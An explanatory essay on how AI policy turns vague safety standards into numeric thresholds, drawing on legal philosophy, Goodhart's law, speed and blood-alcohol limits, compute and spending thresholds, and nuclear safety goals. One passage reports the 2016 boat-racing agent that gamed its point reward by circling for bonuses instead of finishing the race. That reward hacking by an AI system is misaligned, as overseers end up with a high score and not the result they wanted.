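# Turning vague safety standards into numeric thresholds for AI

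## Rules, standards and what a number does

In law and policy, a numeric threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and attaches a consequence to the result. Speed limits and drinking ages are everyday examples. Since 2023 governments and companies have also been writing thresholds for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), largely because they can't directly measure what worries them, such as how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. They measure something else instead. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, required reports from developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The order used this count as a stand-in for judging which models might do harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's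 governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Philosophers of law have long asked why thresholds are imperfect and why lawmakers use them anyway.

### Rules and standards

A standard, such as "drive safely", states a legal requirement in general terms, and someone judges afterwards whether it was met. A rule, such as "do not exceed 55 miles per hour", has its content fixed in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or an official gives a standard its content afterwards. *How to Do Things with Standards* distinguishes them by vocabulary. A rule uses fairly precise, descriptive terms, while a standard uses evaluative terms, such as "reasonable", that take thought to apply. The two tests usually agree. Neither has much to do with simplicity, which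 Kaplow treats as a separate matter. A speed limit that varied with rainfall, tyre wear and the hour of the day would still be a rule, though a very hard one to follow.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a police officer who may ticket all drivers going faster than 55 and nobody else. The officer decides only how fast a car was going. If she were told instead to "ensure safe driving", she would also have to decide which speeds are unlawful and which speeding drivers deserve to be let off. Setting a number moves those judgments from the officer to whoever chose the number, possibly years earlier and certainly without having seen the particular car.

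*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses Schauer's comparison of "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely." It describes the speed limit as much easier to obey and to enforce consistently, even though its purpose is safe driving. Speed in this example is a proxy, the quantity a rule measures in place of what its makers care about.

A numeric speed limit produces two kinds of error. It is over-inclusive when it prohibits driving that its purpose gives no reason to prohibit, such as doing 65 on a straight, dry, empty road at noon, which endangers hardly anyone. It is under-inclusive when it permits driving that it is meant to prevent. Someone doing 50 on ice in thick fog obeys the limit and may well kill somebody. Changing the number reduces one error but increases the other. A limit of 70 would permit the driver at noon but also a good many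 reckless ones, while a limit of 45 would prohibit the driver in the fog along with thousands of harmless people. No number eliminates both errors, because danger depends on more than speed.

Legislators generally know this when they pick the number. When they set the minimum driving age at sixteen, as Schauer points out, they know that age is only a rough guide to responsible driving. They accept the errors because otherwise an official would have to assess every teenager's maturity.

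If the officer corrects errors as she meets them, waving on every fast driver who seems safe and ticketing every slow one who seems dangerous, the limit of 55 is only a rule of thumb. Schauer calls a generalization "entrenched" when it gives officials a reason to decide a certain way even in cases where following it leads to the wrong result. On his account, entrenchment is what makes something a rule, and it comes in degrees. Officials can also correct some errors more comfortably than others. Admitting a guide dog to a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign seems a modest use of authority, whereas stretching the sign to cover bears and pigs looks more like making new law. Schauer adds that this ranking depends on how one weighs wrongful use of official power against wrongful failure to use it. If the same ranking holds for AI, a regulator will find it easier to excuse a harmless model above a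 threshold than to regulate a dangerous one below it.

### Vehicles in the park

Much of this thinking goes back to a 1958 dispute between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller over a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart placed an ordinary car in what he called the rule's core, where nobody doubts that the word "vehicle" applies, and bicycles, roller skates and toy cars in its "penumbra", where somebody has to decide. Fuller replied by imagining a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, yet keeping it out seems to serve no purpose the rule could have had.

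Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller had a better example than the truck on a pedestal, since people can dispute whether the truck is still a vehicle. In the better example, a station forbids sleeping to stop people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is physiologically asleep, and the rule still gives a silly result.

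Fuller's sleeping passenger is the more useful example for numeric thresholds, because it shows that a perfectly clear rule can still give a bad answer. A number shrinks the penumbra of unclear cases, often to almost nothing, since anyone can tell that 56 is more than 55, but it doesn't prevent bad answers. Some of the vagueness also moves into the unit. "More than 10^26 operations" is exact only if the rule specifies which operations count. Even an exact term can become vague later, when it meets a case no one foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture".

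Schauer argues that accepting a rule's bad results is sometimes justified, because it keeps judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting the rule to suit what they believe, perhaps mistakenly, to be the best outcome. The size of this benefit depends on how much one trusts those officials compared with the people who wrote the rule.

### How numeric rules fail

Some misfiring is normal, but sometimes the proxy fails altogether. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls this governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would follow from racing well. The program scored higher by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into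 other boats and occasionally catching fire, and it never finished the race. The article compares the wish to win the race to a law's purpose, the points to the law's text, and the burning boat to what happens once people interpret and enforce that text.

Some rules are misspecified from the start. In 2011 Nevada passed a law on driverless cars whose definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Other rules start out well enough but go wrong later, in three distinct ways.

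*Gaming* a rule means changing the measured number while leaving what the rule was meant to protect unchanged or worse off. A driver who brakes for the speed camera and then speeds up again is gaming the limit. States also game rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path and came down on their targets before completing a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains that these missiles broke no rule, because an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round at least once. They could still strike from space while evading the American early-warning system. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles" until 1979.

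*Ossification* happens when a number stays in force after the conditions that justified it have changed, even if no one is trying to get around it. For example, a road might keep a speed limit that engineers chose for the brakes of 1960. Definitions can ossify too. When the US Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, it expected digital tape recorders to be in every home, and it wrote a definition that left out recordings on computer hard drives. Mp3 players made the law obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover an early one, the Rio.

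*Drift from intent* is the growing gap between what a rule achieves and what it was made to achieve. Gaming, ossification and forgetting what the number was for can all cause it. Suppose a police force starts to judge its officers by how many speeding tickets they write. Patrols will move to wherever speeders are easy to catch, which may not be where people crash. The speed limit will then do less and less for safety, even though no driver has cheated and the limit is still sensible.

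These problems also need different repairs. Changing the threshold does little to stop gaming if people can manipulate the measurement at will. A better speed camera does not help when the speed limit is sixty years out of date. Drift cannot be detected from the number alone, so someone has to measure outcomes, for example by counting crashes.

People often attribute these failures to Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, investigated whether the quantity of money in Britain foreshadowed movements in output and prices, and at first found quite a stable relationship. This suggested that holding money growth to a target should control prices, but the relationships then broke down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil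 shock and the property crash of 1973–74. But in his own account, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed, as a humorous throwaway line, that any regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

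The best-known version is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, quote no source for that wording. They explain that people learn how others assess them and start working towards the metric. They apply this to the standard tests of AI ability, whose results developers use when building the next model, and they think every such test will inevitably decay under enough pressure. Goodhart's sentence is weaker, since it includes "tend to", and broader, since a statistical relationship can collapse without anyone trying to cheat.

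The blunt version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too broad if taken literally. Speed limits have long made speed a target, and slower cars still hit people less hard. The difference seems to lie in how the proxy is connected to the purpose. Speed is part of what makes a crash deadly, so a driver who slows down makes the road safer whether or not he cares about safety. The quantity of money, by contrast, had only moved together with prices in the past. It would therefore help to know, for any AI threshold, whether a developer can change the number without changing the danger.

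### What an AI threshold counts

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. Most of the information in the model comes from pretraining, in which the developer feeds it an enormous body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

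All of these stages consist of arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, roughly speaking. (FLOP per second, which people confusingly write as FLOPS, describes how fast a chip works. The two differ as miles differ from miles per hour.) Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and for pretraining there is a handy estimate:

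training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, or 4. So a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP,

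which falls between 10^25 and 10^26, the two values that appear most often in AI law. Inference needs only the first 2 operations per parameter. An answer of 1,000 tokens from this model costs about 10^15 FLOP, and it would have to give some 60 billion such answers to use as much compute as its pretraining did.

The estimate is rough. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula should count only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model may generate a lot of text for each adjustment to its parameters.

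Compute is an attractive proxy because developers can estimate it before training and because, with the same methods, more of it generally yields a more capable model. But methods improve. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a simple model to label images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, as computing became cheaper and algorithms more efficient. It concludes that a fixed compute threshold will soon be both too broad and too narrow, because more and more developers can afford to cross it while the models below it become steadily more capable.

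AI policy uses three kinds of numbers. Some thresholds bring a developer under a law, with duties such as reporting, once its training compute or another quantity passes a stated value. A capability trigger, which companies write into their published safety frameworks, is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A numeric limit, often called a red line, is a value that developers must not pass at all, or must not pass until they meet a stated condition.

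## Deciding whether to use a number at all

Setting a number takes work before anyone has to obey it. Leaving the matter to judgment postpones that work, and someone must repeat it each time the question comes up. Kaplow based his 1992 economic analysis of rules and standards on this difference.

### When a number pays for itself

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the conduct, foresee the cases and settle the answer in advance. A standard like "dispose of waste safely" is quick to write but takes more work to apply. People who want to obey it must guess what a court will decide, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court must then work out the answer. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question arises. A rule is worth the extra work if the question arises thousands of times in much the same form. When the question is rare or looks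 different each time, much of the drafting goes into cases that never occur.

Suppose, for illustration, that a numeric threshold costs $10 million to design and $10,000 per application, counting both the company's lawyers and the agency's staff, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per application. The threshold then costs less in total if it is applied more than 100 times.

| Applications | Total cost of the number | Total cost of the standard |
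|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.1 million | $2 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $101 million |

The break-even point is the extra design cost divided by the saving per application:

($10,000,000 − $1,000,000) ÷ ($100,000 − $10,000) = 100 applications.

The break-even point rises when the regulated products vary. If they come in five kinds, and a sensible number for one kind is useless for the others, lawmakers need five studies costing $50 million in total, and the numbers pay for themselves only after about 544 applications. Errors can also raise the break-even point. Suppose a number's errors (the harmless cases it catches and the harmful ones it misses) cost $45,000 more per application than the standard's errors. The saving per application halves, and the original break-even point doubles to 200 applications. If the errors cost $90,000 more, the number never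 pays for itself, however often it is applied.

Now suppose ten AI developers each release four models a year. A number that stayed sensible for five years would apply to 200 releases and be a better choice than a standard. If it became outdated after a year, it would apply to only 40, and the standard would be better. The costs are made up, but few models, large differences between them and rapid change do all favour a standard.

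That calculation covers only developers already subject to the law, though. Every company that trains a model needs to know whether the law applies to it. Most are nowhere near the frontier, and nearly all can find out in minutes from a compute count. Only a handful of companies then need to know what the law requires them to do to make their models safe, and those models may differ a lot from last year's. So Kaplow's reasoning supports a number for the scope of an AI law much more strongly than it supports numbers for the duties inside it.

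This analysis is harder to rely on when a mistake could be very large. Judging conduct afterwards is tolerable for a badly parked car, but much less so for a model that helps someone build a weapon. A regulator could instead apply the standard before release, though this would delay the release. A developer may also know what a safeguard really costs when the regulator does not, and it can exploit that to argue for a lenient reading of the standard.

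### Montana's speed limit without a number

Montana had no numeric daytime speed limit for more than twenty years in total. According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from the radio station 930 KMPT, the state had a "reasonable and prudent" law from 1955 until 1974, when the national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect, and returned to it in 1995 after the national limit ended. The Montana Code Annotated (1997) required drivers to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's slope, width and surface, and the view ahead.

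In March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, then gave him a ticket. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable at that spot but offered no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was also narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional bumps from frost. Stanko testified that he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident, but two juries in succession convicted him.

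When the case reached the state's highest court, the judges asked Montana's Attorney General the same question, and he couldn't name a speed either. One judge asked how fast a new car could legally go on a dry, quiet interstate in clear weather, and he replied, "It depends." He also confirmed that about 190 officers were on the road with no specific guidelines telling them exactly when a speed became unlawful.

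In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed clause by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that an average driver would have no idea what speed the law allowed, and that officers, judges and juries were left to make public policy case by case. The statute listed factors but not how to weigh them. The majority also observed that finding a reasonable speed for a hilly road means calculating sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before posting a sign. This is close to Kaplow's point about cost, since engineers calculate once for each bend, while under the statute every driver had to calculate again.

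The dissenters had a fair case. Chief Justice Turnage noted that other drivers had apparently understood the law for forty-three years. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, thought Stanko's driving was plainly unlawful whatever the exact limit, because at 85 he could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. A standard can be too vague to identify the highest lawful speed and still be clear enough to show that a particular driver broke the law. The majority answered that driving 85 on a clear day in light traffic was not clearly unlawful. A week later the Montana Supreme Court (1998) applied its ruling to another driver, Leuchtman, whom the state could not convict on speed alone.

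The ruling left in place Montana's laws against careless and reckless driving, both of which are standards. The court objected only to punishing people for a quantity without telling them how much was too much, and it did so under a doctrine about criminal penalties. A law that made it a crime to train a model with "excessive" compute would probably face the same objection, but a civil duty to take reasonable care with a model would be much less likely to.

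Montana's legislature adopted numeric limits the following year. A later version of the Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* sets limits of 70 mph by day and 65 mph by night on ordinary highways, and lets drivers on two-lane roads exceed the limit by 10 mph while overtaking in a passing zone. Drivers must still go slower when conditions require it, so the state ended up with both numeric limits and a general standard.

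### Blood-alcohol limits

Drink-driving law offers some evidence that numbers save lives. The Montana decision doesn't, because the court was ruling on fairness. Before 1967, British prosecutors had to prove that drink had made a driver "unfit to drive". This caused difficulties, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, because the police had to find a doctor, who usually put the suspect through several tests. The Road Safety Act 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood (0.08% in American usage), whether or not the driver was proved unfit.

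American states started earlier and moved more gradually. *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review of injury prevention, traces the limits back to 1939, when Indiana adopted a presumptive limit of 0.15%. A reading above that counted as evidence of impairment, which the driver could dispute. States began lowering their limits to 0.10% in the 1960s, as evidence about alcohol and fatal crashes accumulated, and later to 0.08%. Many also made the limit "per se". Under such a law, *Preventing Impaired Driving* explains, prosecutors can win a conviction on the reading without other evidence that the driver was impaired.

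Blood alcohol limits catch some drivers who are fit to drive and miss some who aren't. A practised drinker at 0.09% may drive better than a nervous teenager at 0.05%, but only the drinker breaks a 0.08% limit. But a simple measurement replaces most of the argument over whether a driver was fit to drive. A spokesman for the RAC, a British motoring organisation, told the Department for Transport that the breathalyser was central to the 1967 law because it let police assess drivers accurately at the roadside.

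Casualties in Britain fell soon after the drink-driving limit took effect. The MP Marcus Kimball told Parliament of an encouraging reduction that had lasted through the breathalyser's first six months (Hansard, 1968). *The Road Safety Act 1967 and its effect on road accidents* (1969) also found a marked fall, but it was too early to know whether it would last. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies, crashes in which the driver had been drinking caused about 13,000 deaths and serious injuries a year before the limit, about 10,000 ten years later and 6,800 by 1987. However, the government had launched the limit with a major publicity campaign, and much else changed on British roads in twenty years, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the number itself.

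The United States allows a better test, because its states changed their laws at different times. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* recommends 0.08% laws based on a systematic review of nine studies. The CDC Community Guide's *Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports the results, which cover 16 states. In the seven studies that measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes, those deaths fell by a median of 7% after a state adopted the law. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 4% to 15%.

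This is the best evidence on the subject, but these laws typically lowered an existing limit from 0.10% to 0.08%, so the 7% measures the effect of tightening a numeric limit rather than replacing a vague standard with one. It does show that drivers respond to where the limit is set.

*Prevention of Drinking and Driving* describes an American comparison between the first five states to adopt a 0.08% limit and five nearby states that kept 0.10%. In the adopting states, the share of fatal crashes that involved a fatally injured driver at 0.08% or above fell by 16%. The share with a driver at 0.15% or above fell by 18%, even though those drivers were already breaking the old limit. The new law may have deterred heavy drinkers too, or something else may have been changing in the same states. In California, for example, alcohol-related fatal crashes fell by 12% after the 0.08% law, but six months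 later the state also let police seize a driver's licence on the spot, and one study found that most of the effect came after this second change.

Enforcement complicates the foreign evidence as well. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* describes a study of two Australian states that cut their limits from 0.08% to 0.05% before they introduced random breath testing. Fatal accidents fell by 8% in New South Wales and 18% in Queensland, and the testing could not have caused either fall. A comparison of 15 European countries from 1991 to 2003 linked limits of 0.05% or lower with 4.5% fewer road deaths per head. Adjusting for random breath testing reduced this to 3.4%, which was no longer statistically significant. *Evidence From the Decade of Action for Road Safety* found benefits in only four of seven studies from poorer countries. One reported 16% fewer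 deaths in São Paulo two years after Brazil lowered its limit and stiffened its penalties in 2008, while another found no significant change in the death rate after five years.

Blood-alcohol limits deserve their good reputation, but they earned it through police checks as well as a number. Few quantities in AI are tied to danger as closely as blood alcohol is. Driving gets worse in proportion to the amount of alcohol in the blood, and drivers can lower the reading only by drinking less or waiting, both of which make them safer.

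### The case for bright lines

A bright line is a rule so definite that applying it takes almost no judgment. The clearest argument for one is that it gives people notice of what the law requires, which is the point on which Stanko won. A company that knows the line can commit money to a long project without having to guess how an official will later interpret the word "reasonable".

Equal treatment is a separate benefit of a numeric limit. With 190 officers each using their own judgment, two drivers at the same speed on the same road could fare differently depending on who was on duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) mostly favors principles over specific rules, but it grants that vague requirements can lead to bias or arbitrariness, and that specific rules are easier to verify and often cheaper to enforce. An inspector checks whether the company did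 what the rule specifies, and its lawyers have less to dispute.

A numeric threshold also gives companies fewer chances to lobby. They will still press hard while lawmakers are choosing the number, but this happens once, in public, and the result applies to every company at the same time. Under a vague standard, companies can plead special circumstances at every decision, usually in a private meeting where the company knows far more than the official. A regulator that gives way a little each time can end up permitting something it would have refused at the start. To loosen a numeric threshold, someone has to change the number, and others can see that happen.

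Much of the case against bright lines rests on the errors and failures that numbers cause, as the examples of Fuller's sleeping passenger and the Soviet missiles show. Schuett and colleagues add that a company given a fixed list of requirements may tick the boxes and stop thinking, and that it gains little by inventing a better safeguard than the one on the list. A general requirement makes the company look for ways to meet it. This matters more for AI, where many of the remedies don't exist yet, than for drink-driving, where everyone already knows the remedy.

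### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Schuett and colleagues use "principle" for a broad requirement, such as that these systems "should be safe and secure". A principle is similar to a standard, but the company interprets it first, and the regulator then checks whether that interpretation is good enough.

They treat principles and rules as the two ends of a scale and place each requirement on it separately. A requirement should be very specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. The right level of detail also depends on how important legal certainty is and how far the companies' own interests match the aim of the law. The legislature, an agency or a body that writes voluntary technical specifications could fill in the details. The choice depends on which of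 them has the knowledge, how often the text will need updating and whether anyone can supervise the result.

The answers differ even within one law. A legislature could already list the kinds of information that developers must report about their models. But a detailed rule on checking training data for material that might teach a model something dangerous could be useless or even harmful, because the range of risks is still changing. Lawmakers also could not simply leave the details to the bodies that write technical specifications, because those bodies may lack both the expertise and access to the data.

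For most duties, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving towards rules as good practices emerge. Meanwhile, regulators would watch developers closely, possibly from inside their offices, and hire enough experts to judge what they see. One tool would be the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This is far from light-touch regulation. If a government adopted the principles without the supervision, companies would in effect decide for themselves what the law required.

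The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast;
- many safety practices are new;
- developers are the best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
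- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Some of these are more persuasive than others. The mismatch of incentives could support either side, as Schuett and colleagues admit. It is a reason not to let companies interpret their own duties, but also to expect them to game any rules. The last assumption fits companies worth billions but would fit a small developer badly.

The sixth seems the most open to attack. An official who reads a safety case still needs some idea of how safe is safe enough, even if judging a finished plan is usually easier than writing one. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought the field was "still far from a rigorous science of evaluations". If nobody can yet say which test result should worry us, a regulator can't write a good threshold and will also struggle to reject a well-written safety case. Starting with principles allows time to find out, but the proposal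 sets no date by which a principle must become a rule.

Schuett and colleagues thought rules would be the better choice from the start if adequate safeguards existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could improve them about as well as the companies could, and if legal certainty were a main aim of the policy. They did not think these conditions held for frontier AI in general, though they left room for exceptions. They also accepted compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which developers a law should cover, with risk assessments to follow. Their argument is therefore mostly about what developers must do, and it is consistent with what Kaplow's analysis suggests about which developers to cover.

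American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements for power plants, which were burdensome and failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. But the early nuclear regulators knew more about reactors than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, so any detailed number they set at the outset would rest largely on what those companies chose to tell them.

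## Choosing what to count and where to draw the line

American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. Lead is a nearly ideal quantity to regulate. Lead itself causes the poisoning, nobody disputes what it is, and a laboratory can measure it cheaply before a product is sold. The manufacturer can lower the reading only by removing lead.

### Five tests of a quantity

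A numeric threshold should use a quantity that is tied to the harm, knowable before the harm occurs, cheap to measure, hard to manipulate, and understood the same way by regulators and the parties they regulate. Lead content meets all five criteria, but no quantity that lawmakers have proposed for AI does.

Bommasani and colleagues pay particular attention to when a quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but can't test a model until it exists or count its users until it is released. If a law imposed duties about training data on every model with ten million users, developers would learn that the duties applied to them long after choosing the data. It also matters whether an outsider can check the figure. An earlier New York law on AI let each company decide whether the law applied to it, and as a result many companies stayed silent.

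The scores below are rough judgments.

| Quantity | Tied to the harm | Known in time | Cheap to measure | Hard to manipulate | Understood by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair, and weakening | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Development cost | Weak | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Company revenue | Very weak | Good | Very good | Good | Very good |
| AI research spending | Weak | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
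| Measured capability | Good | Late | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Training compute is a reasonably good measure, except that it is only loosely tied to harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that rules built on nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. The article still rates compute above other technical inputs a law could count, such as parameter count or training data size, because compute tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate. Bommasani and colleagues add that compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model.

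Development cost is mostly compute multiplied by a price, so it has the weaknesses of compute and a few of its own. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had developers calculate the cost of a training run from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Two developers could do identical training runs a year apart and calculate different costs.

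Lawmakers care about whether a company can afford the testing and paperwork. Revenue is a decent measure of this, and accountants already calculate it. It seems a very poor measure of danger, because a company with huge sales may have a harmless model and a start-up with no customers may have built a dangerous one. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a quantity that matches the aim of the particular rule. Revenue is a better choice than compute for sparing small firms, but a much worse one for finding dangerous models.

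Measured capability is the closest of the five to what people fear, but it is also the hardest to measure, and a developer can keep it low by testing less thoroughly. Bommasani and colleagues find tests of risk promising but ask which ones to trust. They would use compute, if at all, as a simple first screen to pick out developers for a closer look.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

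In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should regulate the few large companies that build the most advanced models, rather than keep looking for the right property of a model to base rules on. They count five to ten such companies in the United States.

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Many people wrongly expected the next advance to come from much larger training runs. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model did better on many tasks when it had more time to think, but that thinking happens during inference, so a measure of training compute doesn't include it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certain that a smaller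 version, o1-mini, fell below 10^26, although it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but they see two others. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to detect them. One of the main purposes of a frontier AI law is to find this out, so it makes little sense for the law to apply only once somebody knows the answer. Such a threshold would also give developers a reason not to investigate their own models, and for now the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about those models.

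Their other main argument is that some of the danger doesn't come from any particular model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to screen an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might combine dozens of small models, each below the threshold, into one system. A law that applies model by model also has to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. If the duties fall on the company, it can report regularly on whatever it has found in any of its systems.

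Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how American law treats drugs and banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product, because what the maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. But a bank's bad decision can make a sound product risky overnight, so much of the regulation applies to the bank itself. They think AI developers are more like banks.

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They expect leading companies' spending to change more slowly than model design and to be easier for legislators without technical training to follow. Start-ups would be exempt without a special clause.

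A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms involved, the split would be obvious. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small developers. They think the largest developers would still need their own rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers.

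Bommasani and colleagues are wary of thresholds based on a company's general size. Such a threshold could miss DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an influential model with a small staff, and cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. Counting only AI spending would exclude the huge firm but might still miss DeepSeek. Compute and spending thresholds both depend on dangerous models remaining expensive to make, so if that changes, switching from one to the other won't help much.

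The spending threshold also has a vague part. The sample law defines the research that counts by its "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model whose abilities are comparable to typical human cognition. A billion dollars is an exact amount, but an accountant would have to interpret that standard to decide which salaries count toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration and suggest counting only compute spending as one alternative. They also allow for a mixed design, in which a model's compute brings the company under the law but the duties cover the company's conduct more broadly. American states have since passed laws much like that.

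### Working back from a tolerable harm

After lawmakers choose what to measure, they have to decide where to set the threshold. They can work back from the amount of harm they are willing to tolerate, pick a value that covers roughly as many companies or models as they want to regulate, copy a value from an existing law, or negotiate one. Many thresholds come from a mixture of these methods.

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals are the classic example of working back from harm. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission spent several years deciding how safe a nuclear power plant ought to be, and in August 1986 it published a policy statement on safety goals. The goals were meant to guide the commission's decisions, and a plant did not break the law by missing one. The statement began with the standard that people living near a plant should bear "no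 significant additional risk" to life and health.

The commission first turned "significant" into a fraction. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The figure of 0.1% can't be derived from the word "significant". The commission chose it because it was small enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and accepted that a somewhat higher risk might not be significant either. The fraction also leaves out whether the neighbours had agreed to the risk or got anything in return, which could be considered under the original wording.

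The next step was to multiply. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000:

prompt death: 0.001 × (5 × 10^-4) = 5 × 10^-7 a year, or 1 in 2 million

cancer death: 0.001 × (2 × 10^-3) = 2 × 10^-6 a year, or 1 in 500,000

The goal for prompt deaths applies to the average person within a mile of the plant, and the goal for cancer applies to people within ten miles. Both goals count only deaths, so they would leave out almost all the damage from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. More than 100,000 people left their homes and a large area became uninhabitable for years, but no one died promptly of radiation.

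Fatality risks this small are very hard to calculate for a real plant, because the answer depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live as well as on the reactor. Engineers can estimate more confidently how often the reactor's fuel will overheat and suffer severe damage, which they call the core-damage frequency. In 1990 the commission accepted a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Its staff later checked this against the fatality goals. They assumed that the building around the reactor failed to contain the radiation, and estimated that a neighbour would then have about 4 chances in 1,000 of dying of cancer as a result:

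10^-4 × (4 × 10^-3) = 4 × 10^-7 a year

That is a fifth of what the cancer goal allows. The benchmark works less well for prompt deaths. The staff estimate that if radiation escapes early, before people can leave, someone close to the plant has about a 3 in 100 chance of a prompt death. The risk is then 10^-4 × (3 × 10^-2) = 3 × 10^-6, which is six times the goal. The staff therefore use a second benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for large early releases, which lowers the risk to 3 × 10^-7.

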